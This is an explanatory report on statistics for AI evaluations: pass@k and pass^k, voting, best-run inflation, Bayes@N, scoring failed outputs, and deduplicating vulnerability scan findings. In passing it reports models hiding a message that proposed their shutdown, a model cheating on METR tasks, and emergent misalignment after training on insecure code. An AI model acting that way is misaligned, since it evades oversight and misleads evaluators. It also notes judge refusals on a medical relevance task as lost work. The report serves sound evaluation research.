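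Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where a company handles the same kind of request many times. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of their retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8, which requires success on all eight attempts, was about 25%. Another language model played the customer, so the wording of the conversation varied between attempts. The drop therefore includes failures to handle a rephrased request. This is reasonable for a measure of reliability, since real customers also phrase things differently.

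Pass@k can be hard to interpret on such tasks. Li and colleagues restored the database before each attempt, so a wrong refund on the first try had no effect on the second. A real company can't restore its records so easily. They also found that many failed attempts ended normally after making valid changes to the records, so the company might not know that it needed to retry. Qwen3.8-27B found a correct solution to most tasks in this test, with a pass@20 of 89.4%, but its pass^20 was 10.9%, and a customer would usually get just one attempt.

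*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats pass@3 as a sign of capability and pass^3 as a sign of reliability. Pass@k indicates capability best when random guessing rarely succeeds. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing has a pass@5 of 76%. Some developers take a high pass@k as evidence that further training could make a model succeed on the first attempt, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can achieve after training.

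### Systems that choose among their attempts

Some deployed systems make several attempts and return one of them. Their success depends on how well they choose, which pass@k does not measure. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval's problems with one attempt, and when it made 100 attempts per problem, at least one was right for 77.5% of problems. But when they chose the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, without running the tests, they solved only 44.5%. That improvement over one attempt was about a sixth of the possible gain. Choosing by total log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random.

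If the system can run the same tests that decide success, it can achieve its pass@k. Otherwise, an evaluator should treat the whole procedure, including the choice of answer, as a single attempt, repeat it several times and average the results. A fair comparison should also give both systems the same number of attempts, or at least report the cost of each system. The best temperature can depend on the number of attempts. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

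Majority voting can choose an answer without tests. Zhang and colleagues explain the idea behind it, known as self-consistency. A hard problem usually has several lines of reasoning that lead to its one right answer, so that answer should come up more often than any particular mistake. On a question with two possible answers, a vote of five raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 68% but lowers it from 40% to 32%. With more possible answers, voting can help even a model that is right less than half the time. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and three wrong answers come up 20% each, a large enough vote will nearly always be correct.

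Voting removes scattered errors but reinforces repeated ones. Zhang and colleagues found 18 questions in GSM8K on which Llama 3.1 70B gave largely consistent answers over 50 attempts but matched the answer key at most 10% of the time. Checking by hand, they found that eight of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. On the other ten, the model had apparently made the same mistake repeatedly, so voting would have selected the wrong answer.

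An evaluator can estimate the effect of a vote from existing attempts, the same way as pass@k. If six of ten attempts are right, 80 of the 120 possible groups of three contain at least two right answers, so a vote of three has an estimated success rate of 0.667. This estimate counts a vote as correct only if more than half the answers are right, which is too strict when the wrong answers differ.

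Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers, option letters or a detector's yes-or-no labels. For programs or lists of vulnerabilities, the evaluator first needs a rule for which outputs count as the same.

### Why the best run inflates a score

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. The median standard deviation in the coding-agent study was 1.5 points, so reporting the best run would inflate a score by about 1.7 points with five runs and 2.3 with ten. DeepSWE-preview's ten runs on R2E-Gym had this standard deviation, and the best scored 37.0%, 2.6 points above the mean.

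If one developer publishes the best of ten runs and a rival with an equally good model publishes its only run, the first developer will come out ahead ten times out of 11, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the highest. Extra runs make an average more accurate, but they also increase how much the best run overstates the model's performance. The best of 100 runs would be about 3.8 points too high.

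Pass@k takes the best attempt at each task separately, so the score of the best single run does not estimate it. DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 was 52.9%, although none of its ten runs scored above 37.0%. A system with a good way of checking its work could achieve the pass@5 score, but no system can achieve the best run's score on purpose, because the evaluator identified the lucky run only after marking it.

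Choosing the best of several seeds, prompts or training checkpoints by test score inflates the reported result in the same way, on top of any real differences between them. Developers can avoid this inflation by choosing on separate tasks, or by rerunning the chosen version and reporting only the new results.

Reporting only the best run can also hide faults, because readers can't see how much the runs differed. In Zhang and colleagues' 50 runs of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the best run scored 18.6 points higher than the worst, far more than chance would produce if it affected each question independently.

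### A Bayesian version of the average

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, October 2025) proposed replacing both pass@k and the plain average with a method called Bayes@N. Like the Bayesian interval for small tests, it starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, but it does this separately for each question. After *c* successes in N attempts, the estimate for that question is (*c* + 1)/(N + 2), so six successes in ten attempts give 7/12, or 58%. The model's score is the average of these estimates, and a formula gives its uncertainty without relying on the central limit theorem.

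Hariri and colleagues claim that Bayes@N produces stable rankings from fewer attempts than pass@k. They gave 11 models 80 attempts at every question in four mathematics competitions, then measured how many attempts it took for the ranking to match the one from all 80 and stay the same. On HMMT'25, this took 44 attempts on average with Bayes@N and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO'25, the averages were 27 and about 49. On AIME'25, none of these methods produced a settled ranking within 80 attempts.

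These results are evidence for averaging. Hariri and colleagues prove that Bayes@N always ranks models in the same order as their plain averages, so the average would have settled just as quickly. The comparison also favours both of them over pass@k, because each method had to match a final ranking based on the average of all 80 attempts. Simulations with known success rates gave similar results, but the correct ranking there was also based on average success rate. For models A and B above, pass@5 would never settle on that ranking, however many times they were run, because B is more likely to succeed at least once in five attempts. The study does show that evaluators who want to know which model is usually better shouldn't use pass@k in place of the mean.

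Bayes@N adds a measure of uncertainty to the average. In one simulation, two models had average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. Even with 80 attempts per question, the better model came out ahead only 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 attempts. An evaluator who looks at the uncertainty would call such models tied. The paper advises declaring a winner only when the two models' intervals don't overlap, but its own rankings use a weaker test to separate neighbouring models. With 95% intervals of equal width, the non-overlap rule requires a gap about 1.7 times as large as the weaker test does.

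The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it would understate the uncertainty if whole runs shifted together. Its intervals cover only sampling noise, so they apply only to the chosen questions. Its starting assumption also pulls every score towards 50%. A model that gets 90% of questions right in a single run receives a Bayes@N score of 63%. This can change the ranking only when models have different numbers of attempts. For example, a model that averages 90% over ten attempts scores 83.3%, while one that averages 85% over 80 attempts scores 84.1%.

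Evaluators can replace the uniform starting assumption with results from an earlier version of the model. In simulations, this improved rankings when there were very few new attempts, but using 16 old attempts per question made rankings worse once more new results were available. Using earlier results would also give a new model credit for its predecessor's performance, which is hard to justify in a public ranking of competing companies.

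## What should happen to outputs that fail?

Averages, votes and pass@k need a score for every attempt, but some attempts produce no output that can be scored. The evaluator can count these attempts as wrong, exclude them, retry them or report them separately, and this choice can determine which system ranks higher.

### Why outputs fail

| Cause | What happens | What it may reveal about the model |
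|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fault | A server, network or test machine breaks down | Usually nothing, unless the model's own actions overloaded the machine |
| Timeout | The attempt runs past its time limit | Slowness, though the server may be slow instead |
| Truncation | The reply reaches its length limit before the answer | Wordiness, though the limit may be too low |
| Refusal | The model or the company's filter declines the request | Caution about the subject |
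| Unparseable format | The grading program can't find the answer in the reply | Poor compliance with format instructions, though the program may be too rigid |
| Incoherent text | The reply makes no sense | Damage from training or an unsuitable setting |

These causes are easy to confuse. If a reply reaches its length limit just before the answer, a program that searches for a final line can misclassify it as a formatting failure. An empty reply could come from a refusal or a crash.

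*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judge models give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. It counted a reply as a refusal only if the company serving the model flagged it as one. Anthropic labels such replies "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's format label them "content filter", and Google uses "safety" or "recitation". A program that recognises only one of these labels would report no refusals for the other companies' models. Flags can also miss refusals. An apology written in ordinary text counts as malformed if the service doesn't flag it.

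### One test, two winners

Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Errored | Score if errors count as wrong | Score if errors are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 28 | 2 | 70% | 71.4% |
| B | 68 | 20 | 12 | 68% | 77.3% |

Model B leads by about six points when errors are left out, while model A leads by two under the other rule. Both rules treat the models alike, but leaving errors out helps B much more because it has six times as many.

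Worst-case bounds show how much the errored outputs could affect the comparison. A scores 70% if all its errored outputs are counted as wrong and 72% if they are all counted as right. For B, the range is 68% to 80%. B could therefore be from four points behind A to ten points ahead.

B is certain to be ahead if at least five of its 12 missing answers would have been right, and A is certain to be ahead if at most one would have been. If two to four would have been right, the order may also depend on A's two missing answers. Leaving errors out amounts to assuming that B would have answered 77.3% of its missing questions correctly, or about nine of the 12. That is plausible if a server failed at random, but not if B ran out of space on the hardest questions.

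These bounds account only for the uncertainty from missing answers. If the claim is about questions of this kind in general, the usual standard error of four or five points for 100 questions also applies.

Another option is to compare the models only on questions that both answered. Suppose their outputs failed on different questions, leaving 86 shared ones. B correctly answered both questions on which A's outputs failed, while A correctly answered only four of the 12 on which B's failed. Each model has 66 right answers on the shared questions, so B's six-point lead disappears. That lead existed only because B's failures removed hard questions from its own score but not from A's. Comparing on shared questions is fairer, but those questions are easier than the full set.

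### What each rule measures

Each rule answers a different question about the model. Counting errors as wrong gives the share of requests that end in a right and usable answer. Leaving them out gives accuracy among usable answers only. The two are linked, because the first equals the second multiplied by the share of usable answers. For B, that is 0.88 × 77.3%, or 68%. Reporting errors separately means publishing both the share of usable answers and the accuracy among them. This loses no information, but it doesn't produce a single ranking. What the other rules measure depends on the cause of the failure:

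| Cause | Counting it as wrong | Leaving it out | Retrying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fault | Success of the model and the evaluator's equipment together | Accuracy of the model, if faults are unrelated to what it does | Accuracy when the equipment works |
| Timeout | Success within the time limit | Accuracy on attempts that finish in time | Success with extra chances to finish in time |
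| Truncation | Success within the length limit | Accuracy on replies that are short enough | Success with extra chances to be brief |
| Refusal | Success for a user who asks once | Accuracy on requests the model accepts | Success for a user who keeps asking |
| Unparseable format | Success for software that needs an exact format | Accuracy when the model follows the format | Success for software that asks again |
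| Incoherent text | Share of replies that are sensible and right | Accuracy when the model makes sense | Success for a user who asks until the reply makes sense |

Evaluators should usually count refusals and truncated replies as wrong if they want to know how well a model will serve a company's customers, because the customers won't get an answer either. Those who want to know whether a model understands physics have a reason to exclude these outputs, but they then have to account for the possibility that the remaining questions are easier.

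An errored output should never earn credit by default, but it can when the test looks for something bad. In a safety test, an errored reply contains nothing harmful, so a program that records only harmful replies will make a model look safer each time it crashes. Detectors have the same problem. Suppose a vulnerability scanner checks 100 code samples, ten of which contain a flaw, and crashes on 20 of the clean ones. If the grading program treats a missing report as "no flaw found", it credits the scanner with 20 correct results that the scanner never produced.

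### What retrying does

Retrying invalid outputs until every question has a valid answer can raise a model's score even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a model gives a right answer 60% of the time, a wrong one 20% of the time and an invalid one 20% of the time. Out of 100 questions, the first round yields 60 right answers, 20 wrong and 20 invalid. Repeating the 20 invalid ones yields about 12 right, four wrong and four invalid. If this continues, the totals approach 75 right and 25 wrong, which raises the score from 60% to 75%.

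Leaving out the invalid attempts would also give 75%, because 60 of the 80 valid answers are right. The two rules agree here only because every question has the same chance of an invalid answer. Suppose instead that the model always gives a valid answer to half of the questions and gets 90% of them right. On the other half, its answers are right 30% of the time, wrong 30% of the time and invalid 40% of the time. Overall, it still gives 60% right answers, 20% wrong and 20% invalid, but the three rules now give three scores:

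| Rule | Easier half | Harder half | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count invalid answers as wrong | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Retry until valid | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Leave invalid answers out | 90% of 50 answers | 50% of 30 answers | 75% |

Retrying keeps every question in the test. Leaving invalid answers out gives the harder half less weight, because fewer of its answers survive.

Retries are easiest to justify when the fault occurred before the model wrote anything. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, sent 900 questions 50 times each to three OpenAI models. When a request hit a temporary service error, they retried it until it succeeded, but they counted refusals, truncated replies and format failures as failures by the model. Retrying those as well would have given the least reliable model the most extra chances.

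Rerunning attempts that time out is especially misleading. If a model finishes within the limit only when it happens to find a short solution, retries will eventually produce one, and the published score won't reflect that most attempts run too long.

Some products retry automatically. An evaluator testing one should allow as many retries as the product does and count the whole sequence as one attempt, as with systems that choose among several outputs.

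### When the missing answers differ from the rest

Leaving out errored outputs doesn't bias a score if losing an output has nothing to do with the question or the answer. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random. An outage that stops all runs for ten minutes comes close to meeting this condition.

Sometimes outputs are lost more often on some questions than on others, but right and wrong answers to the same question are equally likely to be lost. These data are called "missing at random", which is confusing because the losses can follow an obvious pattern. An evaluator with several runs can correct for the losses by averaging the scores of the valid answers to each question, then averaging across questions. In the example with two halves, this gives 70%, the same as retrying.

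Data are not missing at random if an answer's chance of being missing depends on the answer itself. A model that gets stuck in a proof may keep writing until it reaches the length limit, so its truncated attempts are probably worse than its finished ones, even on the same question. The size of that difference can't be estimated from the finished attempts alone.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 23 models acted against people's wishes in simulated workplaces, for example by hiding a message that proposed shutting the model down. The study collected 628,653 samples. About 6% of samples failed permanently, and another 1% failed at first but succeeded on an automatic retry.

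Järviniemi and colleagues considered two ways failed runs could bias the results. A particular action by the model might crash the simulation, or longer attempts might fail more often and also contain more or less bad behaviour. The error messages showed that over 95% of the failures came from outside the simulations, such as a failure to fetch the key needed to use a model. The failures also came in short bursts during which every new run failed. The researchers concluded that most failures happened before the model had written anything, so they couldn't have depended on its behaviour.

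The logs provide good evidence, but the researchers didn't directly test whether failures and behaviour were related. They had randomly assigned features of each simulation, such as whether the model's goal conflicted with people's, so they could have compared failure rates with and without each feature.

About 21% of the completed samples showed the unwanted behaviour. If nothing were known about the missing 6%, the rate across all samples could be from about 20% to 26%. If the failures with external causes do not bias the rate, only about 0.3% of samples remain in doubt, and they could change the overall rate by at most 0.3 points. That is negligible for an average of 21%, but it matters more where a model showed no unwanted behaviour in a simulation, because a few lost samples could include the only cases of it.

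In *JudgeSense*, failures clearly depended on the model and the subject. One of the four tasks asked each judge which of two passages was more relevant to a query about COVID-19. Each judge received 1,000 requests, covering 250 items in two passage orders and with two wordings of the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% of the same requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

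An evaluation program that counted refusals as malformed replies would report that Sonnet failed to follow the format 41.7% of the time. Among the 751 requests it didn't refuse, the rate was still high, at 22.4%. Clearer format instructions might fix the malformed replies, but a refusal on a medical subject calls for a different judge or prompt.

The refusals also undermine the comparison the study was designed to make, which was how often a judge gave the same verdict under two wordings. A new wording can change whether a judge answers at all, so the wording partly determines which pairs have two answers to compare. Bellibatlu and colleagues left refused pairs out of the main score, which put Sonnet's agreement at 58%. They also calculated a lower bound of 49%, counting every undetermined pair as a disagreement, and an upper bound of 75%, counting every one as an agreement.

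They also repeated the comparison of the three Claude models on the 187 items that all three had answered under both wordings. Each model's estimated sensitivity to wording changed by less than one point, so the difference between the models is unlikely to come from their answering different items. But the shared items include only those that Sonnet was willing to judge, so they can't show how it would have judged the others.

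Treating a refusal as a separate verdict would not help either, because a judge that refused every request would agree with itself 100% of the time and rank first for consistency.

### When the agent crashes its own machine

Infrastructure faults are harder to separate from a model's behaviour when the model runs as an agent, because agents install software and run programs on the test machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the containers, the isolated environments where the agents worked. Most of these faults had little to do with the model's ability to solve the task.

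Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but shut it down as soon as it used more, so a momentary spike in memory could end an attempt that was going well. The official leaderboard used a system that tolerated such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit. The share of attempts lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. A rise at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if resources made no difference.

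The fall in errors can't explain the whole rise. Errors fell by 5.3 points, so even if every rescued attempt had succeeded, at least 0.7 points must have come from something else. In fact, far fewer of the rescued attempts succeeded:

| Change in resources | Change in infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the recommended amount to three times as much | −3.7 points | Within the range of chance |
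| From three times as much to no cap | −1.6 points | Almost +4 points |

In the first step, the extra resources prevented many crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Excluding the crashed attempts under strict enforcement would therefore have overestimated the model. In the second step, success rose more than twice as much as errors fell. With plenty of memory, the agent could use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

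In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models first install a standard set of data science packages, and under tight memory limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needs much less memory. The log records the crash as an infrastructure error, but it depends on the model's approach. Retrying the run would give the model a chance to take a different approach, and excluding the run would hide a weakness on small machines.

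Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher limit, with the limit chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this test and removed about two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. The right multiple will differ between benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it didn't rigorously test other companies' models, so we don't know how much the effect would change a ranking across companies.

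The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which the most advanced models rarely or never reach. Timeouts and errors were less common than in version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the length limit. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit both the time limit and the length limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers say a setting that allows longer outputs might have helped it, but they hadn't switched it on.

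These changes reduce noise but change what the benchmark measures. With eight hours for every task, an agent loses little by being slow. The maintainers also removed two tasks because of refusals. Removing them for every model keeps the comparison fair, but the score no longer reflects a model's tendency to refuse such tasks, which a customer may care about. Scores from version 4.0 therefore can't be compared directly with older ones, and the maintainers require new runs.

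### Right answers that the grader can't read

When an answer is unparseable, the model has given an answer but the grading program has failed to find it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how much this matters for 36 open models on 15 tests. They asked each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" and the answer, then used a program to find that pattern and check the result against the answer key. As a reference, they had a large language model grade the same replies. Its verdicts matched human graders' 97.5% of the time on a sample of 3,212.

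On open-ended mathematics questions, the program couldn't find an answer in over 60% of Llama-3 70B's replies. The model's measured accuracy was 30.4 points lower than under the reference grader, and its average position among the 36 models fell by 13 places. The unparseable replies accounted for 29 of those points, so nearly half of those replies contained the right answer. Counting them all as wrong understated the model's mathematical ability, but leaving them out would have based its score on fewer than 40% of its replies. Replies were also limited to 2,048 tokens, so some of these failures may have been replies cut off before the final line.

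Grading can fail even when few replies are unparseable. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice tests and fell about 18 places, but unparseable replies caused only 0.5 points of that loss. The rest came from answers that the grading program found but failed to match to the key. A count of errored outputs misses these mistakes because the program records them as ordinary wrong answers. Evaluators can find them by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong for each model.

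Neither kind of grading error requires a new attempt. The evaluator can improve the grading program and regrade the stored replies from every model, which takes little work and gives no model a second chance.

On some tests, however, the format is part of the task. Xu and Wu used IFBench, a test of whether models follow detailed instructions. Its official checker gives a strict score and a loose one, which forgives certain surface differences in formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of replies that passed only the loose check rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000. The treatment of these format failures determines whether the newer model looks worse:

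| Treatment of format failures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong (strict score) | 64.6% | 60.7% | −3.9 |
| Left out | 68.1% | 66.8% | −1.4 |
| Forgiven (loose score) | 69.8% | 69.8% | −0.04 |

A company whose software needs replies in an exact format would see the drop, but a person reading the replies would see almost none. Xu and Wu publish both scores but use the strict one as their main result, arguing that software can't distinguish an unreadable answer from a wrong one.

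### Filters that set the headline

Evaluators also remove outputs that they can read but don't trust. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated.

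Counting a cheated attempt as a failure gives the lowest success rate on a task, and counting it as a success gives the highest. Neither shows what the model could have done honestly, because it might have been able to do the task properly, or might have cheated because it couldn't. Leaving cheated attempts out gives a rate in between, but assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its honest attempts. If models cheat most on tasks they can't do, that rate is too high.

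A filter for incoherent text can have a similar effect. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws and found that it then gave harmful replies to unrelated questions. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. The researchers discarded replies that scored below 50 for coherence and classified the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

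This filter makes sense because incoherent replies are weak evidence about a model's values, but training can also change how often a model writes them. Suppose one trained model gives 100 replies, of which 30 are incoherent and 14 of the other 70 are misaligned. Another gives 100 coherent replies, of which 17 are misaligned. The first model's misalignment rate is 20% with the filter and 14% without it. The second model's rate is 17% either way, so filtering changes which model has the higher rate. Publishing each model's share of incoherent replies would show readers why this happened.

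Filters can also remove whole results. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded any combination of judge and task in which the judge repeated its own verdict on an identical prompt less than 90% of the time. They chose this cut-off after a pilot run and acknowledge that it favours their largest result. On the task of rating how well a summary holds together, rewording the instruction reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 points with the filter and 15.8 points without it. The study gives both sets of figures, so readers can see that its conclusions about the four tasks held either way.

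### A procedure for failed outputs

Before the first scored run, the evaluator should write down the limits on time, length and memory, what counts as each kind of failure, how many retries to allow, and which score will decide the ranking. A small pilot on questions outside the test will reveal unexpected failures. If a new kind of failure still appears during the real test, the evaluator should choose a rule without looking at which system it helps, apply it to every system, and disclose the change.

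For every attempt, the program should store the raw reply, the service's status label, any error message, the time and the number of tokens. A label such as "failed" doesn't distinguish a refusal from an outage. For agents, the log should also include the last command before a crash and how much memory the container was using.

Evaluators should retry only attempts lost to faults outside the system under test. Outages tend to come in bursts, so it helps to wait before retrying. Each retry should start from the beginning, and every system should have the same maximum number of retries. If the fault lies in the grading program, the evaluator should regrade the stored replies instead of rerunning the attempts. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now distinguish between changes that require rerunning and those that require regrading. A change in the first number means old results need new runs,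 a change in the second means they need regrading, and a change in the third means they remain valid.

The published results should give the number of failures of each kind for each system. Suppose that, in the example with 100 questions, the logs show that both of A's errors were server faults. Of B's 12 errors, three were server faults, seven were replies that reached the length limit and two were refusals. The evaluator retries the five server faults. A gets one right and one wrong, and B gets two right and one wrong:

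| Model | Right | Wrong | Truncated | Refused | Failures count as wrong | Failures left out | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| B | 70 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 70% | 76.9% | 70% to 79% |

The order of the models still depends on the rule, but the table now shows that this is mainly because of seven truncated replies. To find out what the models can do with more space, the evaluator needs to raise the length limit and rerun both models on all 100 questions. Rerunning only B's truncated replies would give B a second chance that A didn't get on its wrong answers. If the evaluator wants to compare the models under the original limit, A leads by one answer, which is too small a lead to rank them.

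## How should findings from repeated vulnerability scans be deduplicated and compared?

Every run of a test covers the same questions, so an evaluator can compare runs question by question. A vulnerability scan instead returns a list of findings, which are possible problems in the code. The list can be any length, and nobody knows how many real problems the code contains. Two scans can return the same number of findings but different ones, so comparing the totals isn't enough.

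### Equal totals, different findings

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner built at IBM that turns past security fixes into search rules. Ordinary software finds the places in a program that match a rule, and a language model then judges whether each place contains a real flaw. They scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with identical settings. In every run, the same small OpenAI model received the same 8,115 places to judge.

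The ten runs each reported a similar number of findings, between 125 and 147, but together they reported 243 distinct findings. Only 56 of these appeared in all ten runs, and 55 appeared in just one. When a run was missing a finding, it was nearly always because the model had looked at the same place and classified it as a false alarm.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times with each of five configurations of Claude models. It compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk Code, a conventional scanner that follows fixed rules and gives the same output every time. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells that scanner, and they acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with it rather than accuracy.

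With each configuration counted separately, the models matched 158 reference findings in at least one of the five runs and 134 in all five. They also reported 161 findings outside the reference set, of which only 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in a single run.

Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, gave six models four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. They used five prompts per plugin and repeated everything three times. They called a model consistent on a pairing of plugin and prompt if it found the vulnerability all three times or missed it all three times. No model was consistent on all 20 pairings. The results for four of them were:

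| Model | First run | Second run | Third run | Consistent pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |

Qwen 3.5 had the steadiest score, but its result changed on half of the pairings. Gemini and MiniMax tied in the first run, Gemini led in the second, and MiniMax led in the third.

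The consistency figures also make the models look better than they are. No model found one plugin's vulnerability in any of 90 attempts, so every model was perfectly consistent on the five pairings with that plugin. Qwen was consistent on only five of the other 15 pairings.

Overlap between two runs is often measured with the Jaccard index, the number of findings in both runs divided by the number in either. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice on a production codebase and found Jaccard indices from 0.35 to 0.83. They also report that an average run contained 68% to 91% of the combined findings from its pair of runs. This figure is higher but conveys the same information, because with two runs it always equals (1 + Jaccard index) / 2 and so cannot fall below 50%.

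The share of findings that a single run contains also depends on how many runs are pooled. A typical run by Wu and colleagues contained 55% of the findings from all ten runs, which is lower than 68%, but it contained about 81% of the findings from two runs, because a second run added only about 32 findings on average to the first run's 134.

### When are two findings the same?

All of these figures depend on an identity rule, a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same problem. It might compare the type of flaw, the file, the line, or the root cause (the mistake that one fix would remove). The choice of rule affects precision (the share of reported findings that are real) and recall (the share of real bugs that the scanner reports).

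Suppose a small web application has four real bugs. Three are SQL injections, which let an attacker slip commands into a database query. They are at lines 40 and 90 of orders.js and line 25 of users.js. The fourth is a path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, at line 12 of files.js. A scanner makes five reports:

| Report | What it describes |
|---|---|
| SQL injection, orders.js, line 40 | The real bug at line 40 |
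| SQL injection, orders.js, line 38 | The same bug, placed where the program reads the input |
| SQL injection, orders.js, line 200 | No real bug |
| Path traversal, files.js, line 10 | The real bug at line 12 |
| Cross-site scripting, page.js, line 5 | No real bug |

If a finding gets credit for every real bug that it matches, the same five reports give these results:

| Identity rule | Distinct findings | Precision | Recall |
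|---|---|---|---|
| Type, file and line | 5 | 20% | 25% |
| Root cause | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Type and file | 3 | 67% | 75% |
| Type only | 3 | 67% | 100% |

The scanner found two of the four bugs, and only the root-cause rule shows this. The strictest rule doesn't count the path traversal as found because the reported line is off by two, and it counts the repeated SQL injection as a false alarm. The loosest rule counts the bug in users.js as found, even though the scanner reported nothing in that file.

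Grouping findings by root cause is the best rule in principle, but someone has to judge whether two findings share a cause. Galea Curmi and Wilde used a program to find possible matches and a language model to help decide between them. An evaluator should check a sample of these decisions by hand and apply the same procedure to every scanner. The judge should not be shown which scanner made which report.

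A simpler rule can come close to human judgment. To compare scanners on wolfSSL, an encryption library, Wu and colleagues counted a known bug as found if a report named the right file and function. The rule agreed with 59 of 63 decisions people had already made. In two of the four disagreements, it credited a competing scanner with a bug the scanner hadn't identified.

Rules based on location can also merge different bugs. Wu and colleagues' database of findings merged five WordPress reports into one because they shared a file and line, so the researchers corrected that total by hand.

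### From raw reports to a count

The evaluator should choose the identity rule, which determines when two findings count as the same, before seeing which scanner it favours. The evaluator should then put the reports into a common form, because scanners may use different names for the same type of flaw or write file paths differently. *Agentic Security* (2026), which discusses two customers who got different totals from scans of unchanged code, recommends deduplicating by content hash, a short code computed from a finding's content. Identical content always gives the same hash, but changing a single word gives a different one, so the hash should cover only the standardised fields in the identity rule and leave out the model's free-text description.

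The evaluator then merges duplicates within each run. In the Pillow experiment, several rules could flag the same place, so the raw reports included duplicates. The seventh run produced 196 raw reports and the eighth produced 261, a third more. Merging reduced these to 132 and 147 findings, a difference of 11%.

The number of reports merged into each finding is worth recording. In the same experiment, 73% of findings backed by more than one report within a run appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of those backed by a single report. The report counts from a single scan can therefore indicate which findings are likely to recur, but not whether they are real.

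Requiring findings from different runs to have the same line number is often too strict, but if the program allows a small difference, the number of distinct findings can depend on the order in which it compares them. For example, if findings within five lines of each other count as the same, a report at line 10 matches one at line 14, which matches one at line 18, but the reports at lines 10 and 18 don't match each other. Matching every report to a master list of distinct problems, each with a fixed location, avoids this.

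Deduplication produces a table with a row for each distinct finding and a column for each run. The evaluator can count how many findings each run contains, how many the runs share and how many appear in only one run. Reviewers need to check each distinct finding only once, and their verdict applies to every run that reported it, so the same finding can't count as real in one run and false in another.

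### Keeping everything, or only what recurs

An evaluator or user with several runs can keep every finding that appeared at least once (the union), or only those that appeared in some minimum number of runs, which works like a vote. For a real bug, the union works like pass@k, because finding it in one run is enough.

Suppose a program has ten real bugs, and a scanner has an 80% chance of reporting each one in any run. The program also has 40 harmless places that the scanner might mistake for bugs, each with a 10% chance per run. If the runs are independent, the average results are:

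| Findings kept | Real bugs | Spurious findings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from a single run | 8.0 | 4.0 | 80% | 67% |
| In at least one of five runs | 10.0 | 16.4 | Nearly 100% | 38% |
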